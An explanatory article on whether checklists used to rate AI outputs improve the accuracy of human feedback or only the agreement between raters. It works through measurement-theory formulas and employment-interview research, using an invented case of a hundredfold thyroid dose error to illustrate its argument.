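# Checklists in Human Feedback on AI: Do They Make Judgements More Accurate or Only More Consistent?

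## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Human feedback means people's judgements of an AI model's output, such as which of two answers is better, how good an answer is on a scale from one to five, or whether it contains a mistake. Developers train models on these judgements and use them to decide whether a finished model is fit for release. Since late 2024 many developers have replaced the single verdict with a checklist, a list of separate questions about one answer, each judged on its own. Raters who use a checklist usually agree with one another more than raters who give a single verdict. They may agree because the list helps them see how good the answer is, or because they all use the same list, with the same gaps. Agreement figures can be identical in both cases.

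### How people judge AI outputs

The best-known use of these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. Because the reward model scores the answers in this last step, people never see most of the answers that shape the final language model.

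Comparison is the usual way to collect preferences. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, often on a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out a tie, though in training they kept only the winner and dropped the shades. The reward model gives each answer a number, r. Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

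1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A lead of one point means A wins about 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the choices raters made. The formula has no term for correctness. Lambert points out that the winner is often just the better of the two answers, and both may be wrong.

Raters can also grade one answer at a time, for instance from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). Many chat products collect cruder ratings through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. An overall rating is a single judgement of the whole answer. Educational researchers also call it a holistic or global rating.

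A checklist breaks that verdict into separate items. Lambert reprints a ten-item checklist for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. One item requires exactly five artefacts, another requires each to come from a different culture and period, and the softer ones concern engaging language and consistent style. When the items carry weights, the checklist is a rubric. To train a model on a rubric, a developer has a judge mark every item for every answer and converts the weighted share of satisfied items into a training signal, called the checklist reward. The judge is usually another AI model, called a model judge, in large part because it is cheaper. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference at a dollar or more and a model's at less than a cent.

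Developers use the same formats to evaluate models before release, when people or model judges grade a model's responses to a fixed set of prompts. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses checklists that physicians wrote for each question, while the public site Arena uses comparisons. In *JudgmentBench*, a study of legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that people who build such tests rarely justify their choice of format.

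### What oversight needs from the ratings

People can keep control of AI models through feedback only if better and safer answers receive higher ratings, even when the fault in the worse answer is hard to see. This last condition is the hardest to meet. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), crowdworkers flag fewer errors in text with an assertive tone, and both people and model judges shift their preferences towards answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the content is correct.

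Serious errors in medical advice can be hard for raters to notice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on cases that general physicians had sent to specialists for advice. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard to notice because the missing advice isn't in the text. Wu and colleagues add that the more accurate a model is in general, the more readily its users accept its remaining errors.

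Random rating mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but when most raters make a mistake in the same direction, the reward model learns it as if it were a preference. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy with little bias, while AI judgements have little noise and more bias. Lower noise may therefore not be worth having if it comes with more bias.

### An answer with the wrong dose

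Suppose a woman newly diagnosed with an underactive thyroid asks an AI model how to take levothyroxine, the hormone tablet that treats it. The model's answer is clear and friendly, but it tells her to start on 5 milligrams a day. A common starting dose is 50 micrograms, so the answer is a hundred times too high, even though the wrong figure looks smaller. The case is invented, but it is based on one in *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), where a model judge using the same checklist gave indistinguishable scores to a safe answer and one with a hundredfold dose error.

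Two nurses first give the answer an overall rating from 1 to 5. One likes it and gives it a 4. The other finds it long-winded and gives it a 2. Neither notices the unit. They then judge the same answer with a checklist, marking yes or no for whether it contains each of the following:

1. an explanation of what levothyroxine does
2. a starting dose
3. an instruction to take the tablet once a day
4. advice to take it on an empty stomach
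5. a warning that coffee, calcium and iron interfere with it
6. the date of the first follow-up blood test
7. the signs of too high a dose
8. a reminder to tell the doctor about heart disease or pregnancy
9. advice not to stop without asking the doctor
10. plain language throughout

Both nurses mark yes ten times, so the answer gets a perfect score. They were two points apart before and now agree completely, but the patient still has instructions to take a hundred times her dose.

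The answer contains a starting dose, so "yes" is the right mark for item 2. If the item had read "a starting dose between 25 and 100 micrograms a day", both nurses would have marked "no" and agreed just as completely.

Farrow and colleagues planted thirteen kinds of medical error in otherwise unchanged answers. Besides wrong dosages, these included a slightly wrong blood-pressure target, a drug that the patient's condition rules out, and advice to wait when chest pain needs attention. On three medical benchmarks, the planted errors often did not change checklist scores.

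### Reliability, validity and the criterion

Reliability is how far ratings repeat when another rater, or the same rater on another day, judges the same thing. Validity is how closely ratings track what they are meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links low reliability to random error, which varies from one judgement to the next, and low validity to systematic error, which pushes judgements in a constant direction. The nurses' ratings of 4 and 2 were unreliable. Their checklist marks were reliable but not a valid measure of safety, because both nurses made the same mistake for the same reason. A mistake that all raters using a protocol make together is a shared error, and it raises agreement without raising accuracy.

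Validity also depends on what the ratings are for. The ten marks might measure very well whether an answer covers the topics of a good patient leaflet, and they are invalid only when someone uses them to judge whether the answer is safe to follow.

Researchers easily confuse the two properties, partly because reliability is much easier to measure, requiring only a second rater. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* warn against the common assumption that people who rate consistently under clear decision rules must be rating the right thing. Yang and colleagues note that raters may instead converge on surface features that are only loosely connected to quality.

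To measure validity, a researcher needs something outside the ratings to compare them with. Psychologists who study hiring call this the criterion, and typically use later job performance. For the thyroid answer, it could be the verdict of a pharmacist who checks every statement against a reference work. In an experiment, it could be the researcher's knowledge that the dose is wrong, having planted the error. Researchers then usually measure validity as the correlation between the ratings and the criterion, and unreliable ratings limit how high that correlation can be.

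Most papers on AI use "criterion" to mean an entry in a rubric. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines a rubric as a collection of "criteria", each with a weight. Here, those entries are called items, and "criterion" means only the outside standard.

No criterion is perfect. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a study of how to measure the work of American soldiers, describes the psychologist Robert Thorndike's idea of an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal that a selection or training programme serves. For medical answers, this would be something like the health of every patient who follows the advice. Nobody can collect that information, so researchers use approximations, which go wrong in two main ways.

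Criterion contamination occurs when the ratings influence the outside standard, or when the two share some irrelevant content. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the American society of industrial psychologists, gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee did very well on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions at work. The test appears to predict performance partly because the supervisor knew the score. The pharmacist would contaminate the criterion by looking at the nurses' ten marks before giving a verdict. A preference for tidy formatting shared by the pharmacist and the nurses would also contaminate it. The National Research Council notes that contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor is correlated with the measure under test, as a shared preference would be.

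Deficiency is the part of the target that a measure leaves out. The ten-item checklist is deficient because no item asks whether the dose is correct. A criterion can be deficient too. If the pharmacist confirms only that the answer names the right drug and warnings, the checklist and the criterion both omit the dose, and a study that compares them will report excellent validity. A third nurse who noticed the dosing error and gave the answer a 1 would look like a poor rater. The National Research Council singles out this kind of distortion, in which a faulty criterion makes one predictor look better and another look worse.

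In research on AI, the criterion is often just another set of human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that those ratings may be invalid, and that researchers do not always test model judges on the same question the human raters answered. They examined three papers that used SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human scores for qualities such as fluency. Only one of the three gave its model judge the definition of fluency that the human raters had received.

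### What a checklist changes

Moving from an overall rating to a checklist changes what raters look at, how they score it, and how their scores are combined into one result. A developer could change any one of these without changing the others.

The most obvious thing a checklist changes is what the nurses pay attention to. Neither will forget to look for the follow-up blood test, which matters a lot if omissions cause most of the severe harm. But a list also confines their attention to what its author thought of in advance, and Yang and colleagues note that it can leave out qualities that experienced judges recognise but find hard to write down. One could change attention alone by giving the nurses the ten items as reminders and still asking for a single grade.

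Scoring is the form in which raters record their judgements. A yes-or-no answer, or a grade with a written description of each point, leaves less room for personal standards than a plain 1-to-5 grade. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), an answer scores 1 for harm avoidance if it recommends a treatment that the patient's details directly rule out, and 2 if it omits an essential safety warning. Someone has to write the safety requirements for each case before seeing any answers. Even so, raters may let a good general impression of an answer influence their marks on individual items, which is known as the halo effect.

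A rater who gives an overall rating weighs everything mentally, whereas a checklist normally combines the item scores with a fixed formula, which psychologists call mechanical combination. This can hide a serious error. Suppose the nurses' list gains an eleventh item, on the correct dose, with the same weight as the rest. An answer that fails only that item still scores 10 out of 11, or 91 per cent. The rubric in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) has the same problem. It gives medical safety extra weight, but that weight is only 0.167 of the total, so an answer with no marks for safety and full marks elsewhere would still score 83 per cent. The paper therefore records critical failures separately, and the *Proposed Rubric* also keeps a safety flag separate from the numerical score.

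Weights can also favour the wrong items. Aich and colleagues had a panel of five simulated experts judge which items in expert-written rubrics were essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, the weights tended to favour items the panel thought less essential.

Most comparisons of checklists with overall ratings change attention, scoring and combination at the same time, so they cannot show which change made the checklist do better or worse.

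### Three possible results

A checklist may reduce random error. The nurses' overall ratings differed because one of them dislikes long answers, and either might have graded differently on another day. Answers to narrow questions are less affected by taste and mood, so the scores move closer together and, if the questions are sound, closer to the real quality of the answer being graded.

A checklist may also improve coverage of the target. An item on the correct range of doses, or on a warning the answer left out, adds something to the rating that both nurses would otherwise have overlooked. Accuracy can then rise even if the nurses already agreed well.

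Or the checklist may supply a shared but incomplete standard, as the original ten items did. The nurses then agree more because they ignore the same things. Their accuracy may stay the same or fall. A nurse who would have caught the milligram error while forming her own view of the answer might well miss it while working through ten questions about something else.

The same list can have all of these effects, depending on the answer. The ten items would work well on an answer that left out the blood test, but they failed on the one with the wrong dose. How often each effect occurs depends on which mistakes AI models make and how many of them the list's author foresaw.

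## How agreement and accuracy are linked in measurement theory

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how random error weakens the correlation between two sets of scores. Researchers can use his formula to calculate how much accuracy a checklist should add if it only makes raters more consistent. The formula is easy to misuse because it treats a mistake that all raters share the same way as knowledge they all share.

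### Random error and the ceiling on validity

Classical test theory, which grew out of Spearman's work, divides each score into a true score and random error. The word "true" is misleading. In *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017) use a thought experiment to explain the true score as the average we would get if we measured the same thing in the same way a great many times. If a thousand nurses marked the thyroid answer with the ten-item checklist, nearly all would give it 10 out of 10, so its true score on that checklist is about 10, even though the answer is dangerous.

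Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Researchers usually estimate the reliability of ratings by having two people rate the same answers independently and correlating their scores. Spearman's attenuation formula then reads:

observed correlation = true-score correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of criterion)

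Schmidt and Hunter (1999), in *Theory Testing and Measurement Error*, apply the correction for measurement error to two imaginary studies of the correlation between perceptual speed and general mental ability. One researcher uses tests with a reliability of .90 and finds a correlation of .45. The other uses shorter tests with a reliability of .60 and finds .30. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities gives .50 in both studies, so their results agree. Schmidt and Hunter also criticise the habit of treating a reliability of .70 as good enough. If one measure has that reliability and the other has no error, the observed correlation is 84 per cent of its real size, and if both measures have it, the figure falls to 70 per cent.

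The formula also limits how valid ratings can be. Neither the true-score correlation nor the reliability of the criterion can exceed 1. With both set to 1, the formula gives the highest validity that ratings of a given reliability can reach:

validity ≤ √reliability

The same limit applies when the noise is in the criterion. In *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings*, Shen, Cucina and colleagues start from a reliability of .52 for one supervisor's ratings of an employee. The square root of .52 is .72, so even a test that predicted true performance perfectly would correlate only .72 with those ratings.

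Suppose a checklist raises reliability from .45 to .75. The ceiling on validity rises from .67 to .87, but validity itself may not change. To predict that it will rise, we have to assume that the true-score correlation stays the same, meaning that the checklist measures the same thing as the overall rating, with less noise. Validity would then grow by a factor of √(.75/.45), or about 29 per cent. Schmidt and Zimmerman later used this reasoning to ask whether structured job interviews predict performance better only because they are more reliable.

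### Averaging several raters

A developer can also reduce random error by asking more people. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters when each has reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For supervisors, Shen and colleagues get a reliability of .52 with one rater, .68 with two and .76 with three, so each extra rater adds less than the one before. If a single overall rating of an AI answer has a reliability of .45, the average of four has a reliability of .77. That is slightly higher than the imagined checklist's .75, but it takes three more raters.

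The formula requires ratings from different people. If a nurse who dislikes long answers rates the same answer four times, that dislike affects all four ratings. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996) found in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* that raters were more consistent with themselves than with one another on every aspect of job performance, which suggests that some of the differences between raters are stable.

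### Target, shared error and rater-specific error

Four overall ratings and one checklist may have almost the same reliability and very different accuracy. To see why, divide the variance of the ratings into three parts. T, for target, comes from real differences in quality between the answers. S comes from shared error, and E from mistakes peculiar to one rater. Two raters have T and S in common, so the correlation between them is:

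reliability = (T + S) / (T + S + E)

Only T connects a rating with the real quality of the answer. The covariance of the two is T, and dividing it by their standard deviations, √T and √(T + S + E), gives:

validity = √(T / (T + S + E))

This assumes a perfect criterion. Shared error raises reliability exactly as much as real signal does, and it adds nothing to validity.

Biologists have the same problem. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation*, describe how a mistake in preparing a blood or tissue sample can shift the readings of every substance in it. Spearman's formula covers only independent errors, which always move a correlation towards zero. Shared errors can increase it, and collecting more samples does not remove them. If the two readings measure the same underlying quantity, the formula Saccenti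 and colleagues derive reduces to the reliability formula above.

The table compares an overall rating with four checklists that might replace it. The figures are invented, and T, S and E add up to 1 in each row.

| Protocol | T | S | E | Reliability | True-score correlation | Validity, one rater | Validity, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | .40 | .05 | .55 | .45 | .94 | .63 | .83 |
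| Checklist: less random error only | .60 | .075 | .325 | .675 | .94 | .77 | .89 |
| Checklist: added shared error | .40 | .35 | .25 | .75 | .73 | .63 | .70 |
| Checklist: lost signal | .30 | .50 | .20 | .80 | .61 | .55 | .59 |
| Checklist: real gain | .70 | .02 | .28 | .72 | .99 | .84 | .94 |

One rater's validity equals the true-score correlation, √(T / (T + S)), multiplied by the square root of the reliability.

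The checklist that reduces random error removes about 60 per cent of the rater-specific variance and changes nothing else. T and S make up larger shares of the total variance only because the total is smaller. Validity rises from .63 to .77, exactly as Spearman's formula predicts.

With added shared error, the nurses' individual mistakes are replaced by mistakes they have in common. Reliability reaches .75, from which the formula would predict a validity of .82, but actual validity stays at .63. The lost-signal checklist is worse because it also distracts nurses from faults they would have noticed without it, which lowers T. It has the highest reliability in the table and the lowest validity.

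The checklist with a real gain has a reliability of only .72. Its validity is .84, higher than the .80 that reliability alone would predict, because the checklist also reduces shared error relative to signal. An item on the correct dose range could have this effect. A developer who chose the checklist with the highest agreement would pick the least accurate of the four.

Averaging widens these differences. Averaging four raters' scores reduces E to a quarter and leaves T and S unchanged. For overall ratings, the validity of the average is √(.40 / (.40 + .05 + .1375)), or .83. For the checklist with added shared error, it is √(.40 / (.40 + .35 + .0625)), or .70, even though the average has a reliability of .92. The two protocols were equally accurate with one rater each, but with an unlimited number of raters, validity would reach .94 for overall ratings and .73 for the checklist. Random mistakes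 also partly cancel out in reward-model training, so the figures for several raters are probably the better guide to its results.

A contaminated criterion can hide the shared error. Suppose a researcher compares marks made using the checklist with added shared error to those of an expert panel that used the same checklist. Both sets of marks contain the same S, so they correlate .75. The researcher then corrects for unreliability by dividing .75 by √(.75 × .75) and gets 1.00, when the right answer is .73. *True scores, latent variables, and constructs* (2002), a reply to Schmidt and Hunter, makes the general objection that a true score is not the quality a test is supposed to measure, so removing random error leaves open whether the test is valid.

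Agreement can also overstate how well ratings of one answer describe the model that wrote it. Schmidt and Hunter discuss the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people make up stories about pictures and psychologists score the stories. Two psychologists' scores for the same stories might correlate .70. If the same people told new stories on another day and a different psychologist scored them, the correlation between the old and new scores might be .30 or less. Similarly, if two nurses agree about a model's answer to one question on levothyroxine, their agreement doesn't show whether the model would do as well with the next patient's question.

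### When the items agree too well

Items on a checklist can also agree with one another, meaning that answers that pass one item tend to pass the rest. Test designers usually measure this with Cronbach's alpha. When all the items have the same variance, alpha is the Spearman–Brown formula with items in place of raters. Many designers drop items that lower alpha.

In 1954 the psychologist Jane Loevinger gave the name "attenuation paradox" to the finding that greater reliability can mean lower validity. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, retells Ledyard Tucker's 1946 explanation. If a test's questions are all equally hard and correlate perfectly, anyone who passes one question passes them all, so the only possible scores are zero and full marks. The test then shows only whether each person's ability is above or below a single level. Tucker (1946), in *Maximum Validity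 of a Test with Equivalent Items*, calculated that scores on a hundred-question test follow ability most closely when the questions correlate less than .3 with one another.

This would happen with a checklist that listed only things every competent answer contains. Competent answers would score 10, hopeless ones would score 0, and two competent answers would tie even if one contained much better advice. That is a problem in training, where the useful comparisons are often between two decent answers.

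Psychologists disagreed about how much the paradox matters in practice. Replying to Loevinger, Lord (1954) argued in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* that the ordinary correlation coefficient is unsuitable here because it assumes a straight-line relation. A coefficient that allows for curves makes the paradox rarer but does not eliminate it, and Lord thought people greatly exaggerated how often it occurs in real tests. A later simulation in *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?* (Linacre, 1996) supports this. Across a thousand simulated groups of people taking a forty-item test, validity rose with reliability over most of the range and dropped only where reliability was very high.

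A less extreme conflict is much more common. In 1957 Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser described a trade-off between bandwidth and fidelity, or breadth and precision: in a limited time, a test can cover many things roughly or a few things precisely. Its effect on validity follows from a formula that Smits and colleagues give. For k items with equal variance, each correlating v with the criterion and r with every other item, it simplifies to:

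validity of the total = v × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

If ten items each correlate .30 with the criterion and .50 with one another, alpha is .91 and the total score has a validity of .40. If they correlate only .10 with one another, alpha falls to .53 but validity rises to .69, because the items measure different parts of the target instead of repeating the same part.

This does not contradict the ceiling of √reliability. Smits and colleagues explain that alpha is only a lower bound on reliability, and a loose one when items have little in common. A broad checklist's reliability may therefore be higher than its alpha.

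Smits and colleagues tried both approaches on real data. They had 242 patients' answers to ten questions about depression, and each patient's diagnosis from a clinical interview. They chose one set of five questions to maximise alpha and another set of five to maximise the correlation with the diagnosis.

| Five questions chosen for | Alpha | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with one another | .80 | .33 |
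| Prediction of the diagnosis | .63 | .40 |

Only one question appeared in both sets. The predictive set included the question most weakly related to both the other nine and the diagnosis, apparently because it added information the others lacked. The validity of .40 equals that of the full twenty-question version, whose alpha was .93. It is probably slightly too high, because the questions were chosen and tested on the same patients.

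Clifton's (2020) *Managing Validity Versus Reliability Trade-Offs in Scale-Building Decisions* traces conflicts between reliability and validity to systematic error that items share, and adds that test designers mostly resolve them by sacrificing validity. The thyroid checklist could easily lose validity in the same way. Two more items on how to swallow the tablet would probably raise its alpha. An item on the correct dose might lower it, because an answer can get the dose wrong and everything else right. Dropping items on which raters disagree carries a similar risk, because it would keep "contains a starting dose" but might remove "the dose suits this patient".

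A developer who only wants to catch dosing errors should use a narrow checklist about doses, but a broad target may need a broader measure. Ones and Viswesvaran (1996), in *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection*, reviewed evidence that broad personality measures may predict overall job performance better than narrow ones. The overall quality of an AI answer is also a broad target, which gives some reason to expect problems with a short, uniform checklist.

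### Assumptions that can fail

In the three-part model, anything that only one rater notices counts as error. Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, object that raters also differ for systematic reasons, so the correlation between them can overstate or understate reliability. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, answer that this objection would rule out all the traditional measurement models for job ratings. Shen and colleagues add that an employer cares about what supervisors' ratings have in common. That is reasonable for a company, but less so for a panel of medical experts. If only the pharmacist on the panel notices a wrong dose, the pharmacist's low mark counts as rater-specific error in the model, and averaging dilutes it.

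Errors may also depend on quality, although the model assumes they do not. If longer answers are better on average, raters' shared preference for length is a rough signal of quality. Validity is then higher than the formula predicts, but only while length and quality are correlated.

Another assumption is that the target is a single quality. Revelle and Garner, in *Measurement*, analyse ten questions about everyday tasks, five on housework such as ironing and five on jobs such as changing fuses. Alpha was a respectable .77, although the two groups of questions were almost unrelated and a factor common to all ten explained only about 15 per cent of the variance in total scores. A checklist that adds up medical accuracy and warmth could have an equally high alpha even if the two qualities were almost unrelated.

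Reliability depends on the answers as well as on the raters. If the real variance in quality doubled and the errors stayed the same, the reliability of the overall rating in the table would rise from .45 to .61. It is therefore risky to compare a checklist's reliability in one study with an overall rating's reliability in another. Correlations also don't reflect leniency. If every rater adds a point to every answer, reliability and validity do not change, but more answers will pass a fixed safety threshold.

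The correction for random error is unstable in small samples. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was .80 but the corrected estimates ranged from .38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. Schmidt and Hunter regard values above 1 as ordinary sampling error, which averages out over many studies. A single experiment with a few raters cannot average out this error.

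Lord pointed out that a single validity coefficient for a whole group averages very mixed information, and preferred to ask how well a test separates cases for a particular decision. In AI safety, for example, a checklist could have a validity of .84 over a thousand medical answers even if all ten answers that contain a fatal dose get full marks on it.

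## Employment interviews checked against later performance

Researchers have compared hundreds of job interviews with the later performance of the people hired. Some interviewers followed a fixed list of questions and a scoring guide, while others asked what they liked. These studies are the largest body of evidence that tests structured and unstructured judgement against an outside criterion. Structured interviews usually predict job performance better, but specialists still dispute how much better and whether greater reliability is the only reason.

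### What a structured interview fixes

In a structured interview, the employer writes the questions in advance, asks every candidate the same ones and rates the answers against a guide. McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, mention a question in which candidates must choose between winning a coveted award for cutting costs and helping a colleague who will earn the company a large profit. In an unstructured interview, candidates usually get different questions and the interviewer seldom has a scoring guide.

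In *A Meta-Analysis of Interrater and Internal Consistency Reliability of Selection Interviews*, Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995) pooled 111 estimates of how far interviewers agree. They distinguished between standardizing the questions, the scoring of replies, and the way several ratings are combined. These correspond closely to attention, scoring and combination in a checklist for AI answers. They found that several ratings were useful when a formula combined them, but found no evidence of this when interviewers combined them in their heads.

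Standard questions also control what the candidate talks about, which makes the comparison with AI weaker. The two nurses read the same text about levothyroxine, but two interviewers who meet a candidate on different days may hear quite different things. A fixed set of questions makes their evidence more alike. Conway and colleagues found that standard questions improved agreement more between interviewers who met candidates separately than between members of a panel, who hear the same replies anyway. People who rate the same AI answer are in the panel's position, so a checklist can't give them this part of the benefit.

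Agreement within a panel can also be misleading. *Employment Interview Reliability*, a later meta-analysis of 125 estimates with a total sample of 32,428, gives an average reliability of .74 for panels and .44 for separate interviews. If a candidate has a bad day, the whole panel sees a bad interview and agrees about it. About 30 per cent of the variance in panel ratings therefore seems to be shared by everyone in the room but not to carry over to another interview. Panels were also not more accurate in McDaniel and colleagues' data, with a mean validity of .32 against .43 for single interviewers. Differences between jobs and employers may explain some of that gap.

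### Structured and unstructured interviews compared

McDaniel and colleagues collected 245 correlations between interview ratings and later outcomes, covering 86,311 people. The outcome was usually either job performance, for which they preferred a supervisor's rating, or performance in formal training. The training figures below include only interviews about the job.

| Outcome | Interview | Correlations | People | Observed validity | Corrected for error in the outcome | Also corrected for range restriction |
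|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | Structured | 106 | 12,847 | .24 | .31 | .44 |
| Job performance | Unstructured | 39 | 9,330 | .18 | .23 | .33 |
| Training | Structured | 26 | 3,576 | .21 | .24 | .34 |
| Training | Unstructured | 30 | 47,576 | .23 | .25 | .36 |

The first correction uses the attenuation formula, with assumed reliabilities of .60 for job performance and .80 for training. The second correction is much larger and adjusts for employers seeing the job performance of only the people they hire.

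Structured interviews predicted job performance better than unstructured ones (correlations of .44 and .33), but they were no better at predicting success in training. One study of 37,862 people makes up four-fifths of the sample used to test unstructured interviews against training success, though it does not seem to explain the result. *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2013) reanalysed the same collection of studies with a method that gives small studies more weight, and found observed correlations with training success of .21 for structured interviews and .20 for unstructured ones.

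Results for structured interviews also varied much more from study to study. McDaniel and colleagues estimate that about one in ten structured interviews has a validity below .09 for job performance. For unstructured interviews, the equivalent cutoff is .17. An employer with a bad list of questions could therefore predict performance less accurately than one with no list.

These comparisons are between studies, and employers did not assign candidates at random to one type of interview. Employers who write careful scoring guides may also hire for different jobs or assess their staff more carefully. The unstructured interviews studied were probably better than ordinary ones, because interviewers had to give a rating before anyone could calculate a correlation. McDaniel and colleagues expect the short, casual conversations common in business to predict performance less well. This matters less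 for judging AI answers, because an overall rating is also a number.

### Whether reliability explains the gap

Conway and colleagues used their reliability data to estimate the highest validity that interviews could reach, at .67 for highly structured interviews and .34 for unstructured ones. Both limits are lower than the square root of reliability alone would suggest. Oh and colleagues take reliabilities from the same work and adjust them to .84 for structured and .71 for unstructured interviews in a full group of applicants. Reversing that adjustment gives reliabilities of about .65 and .37 among people already hired, which would allow validities of up to .81 and .61. Conway and colleagues presumably allowed for other losses as well.

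Schmidt and Zimmerman (2004), in *A counterintuitive hypothesis about employment interview validity and some supporting evidence*, tested whether structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones only because their scores are more reliable. If so, both types should predict performance equally well once measurement error in the interview scores is removed. They took validity estimates from earlier meta-analyses, corrected them for this error, and compared the results in four data sets on job and training performance.

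One data set supported the hypothesis. In another, structured interviews had a higher true-score correlation with performance ratings, so they must have captured something more relevant. In the other two, unstructured interviews had the higher true-score correlation. Structure had made the interviews in those two sets more consistent, but their content was less relevant, possibly because of the structure.

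A rough calculation shows how the answer can change with the data. If structured and unstructured interviews differ only in their reliabilities, .65 and .37, the validity of a structured interview should be √(.65/.37), or 1.325, times that of an unstructured one. The table applies this ratio to McDaniel and colleagues' figures and to a collection that Huffcutt and colleagues published in 2014, as reported by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Only 10 of the 91 studies in Huffcutt's main analysis were also in McDaniel's. All validities here are corrected for error in the outcome but not for range restriction.

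| Data | Unstructured | Structured, if only reliability differs | Structured, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDaniel, job performance | .23 | .30 | .31 |
| McDaniel, training | .25 | .33 | .24 |
| Huffcutt, job performance | .17 | .23 | .46 |

In McDaniel's job-performance data, reliability explains almost the entire advantage of structured interviews. For training, structured interviews do worse than their reliability would predict, like the imagined checklist that lost signal. Huffcutt's data suggest a large gain beyond what reliability explains. The calculation assumes the same two reliabilities in every row, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but modest changes would not turn .23 into .46.

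Schmidt and Zimmerman also found that the average of three to four independent unstructured interviews predicts job performance as well as one structured interview with a single interviewer. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a similar result. If one unstructured interview has a reliability of .37, the average of three has .64 and the average of four .70, compared with .65 for the structured interview. The interviews have to be separate because if the candidate had a bad day, all four members of a panel would see it. Averaging several overall ratings may also be an alternative to using a checklist for AI answers.

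### The dispute over range restriction

Suppose a firm interviews 200 people and hires the 100 with the highest scores. It later finds out how well those 100 work, but learns nothing about the others. The scores of the people it hired all lie in the top half, and their standard deviation is only about 60 per cent of the applicants'. With the weak candidates missing, the correlation between interview and performance shrinks. This is direct range restriction, and the usual correction is:

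corrected correlation = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and U is the applicants' standard deviation divided by that of the people hired. If r is .30 and U is 1/.60, the corrected correlation is .46.

The firm might instead hire the top half of applicants on a written test and interview them afterwards for research. Selection then restricts the range of interview scores only indirectly, to the extent that they correlate with test scores. Sackett and colleagues calculate that even if this correlation is .50, the standard deviation of employees' interview scores is about 92 per cent of the applicants'. The same formula then raises a correlation of .30 between interview scores and performance only to .32.

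Oh et al. and Sackett et al. agree that most range restriction in these studies is indirect. Oh et al. conclude that earlier corrections for it were too small, while Sackett et al. conclude that they were much too large.

Oh and colleagues begin with McDaniel's finding that the interview scores of people who were hired had, on average, 68 per cent of the applicants' standard deviation. Interview scores contain true differences between candidates and random error. If the employer hired on something else, selection could narrow the true differences but had no effect on the error. To bring the total down to 68 per cent, the true differences must have shrunk further:

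(ratio of true standard deviations)² = (.68² − (1 − reliability)) / reliability

The ratio is .60 for structured interviews, which have a reliability of .84 among applicants, and .49 for unstructured interviews, which have a reliability of .71. The less reliable interview therefore gets the larger correction. Estimated validity for job performance rises from .473 under the correction for direct restriction to .562 for structured interviews, and from .343 to .556 for unstructured ones.

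This result depends on using .68 for both types of interview. That figure is an average from only 14 studies, and if selection had reduced the spread of unstructured scores less, the correction for unstructured interviews would be smaller. By Oh and colleagues' figures, structure makes interview scores more reliable but slightly less related to job performance. After the remaining random error is removed from the interview scores, the true-score correlation is about .61 for structured interviews and .66 for unstructured ones.

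Sackett and colleagues object to how researchers obtain such figures. Researchers can measure the spread of applicants' interview scores only in studies of applicants, where the interview may well have influenced who got the job. Meta-analysts then apply the average from those few studies to the whole collection, including studies of existing employees, whose interview scores played no part in hiring them. In Huffcutt's collection, 74 per cent of studies were of existing employees. Huffcutt and colleagues assumed that employers had selected these employees from the top 5 per cent of applicants, but assumed a hiring rate of about 50 per cent in the other studies. Sackett and colleagues found no basis for the difference.

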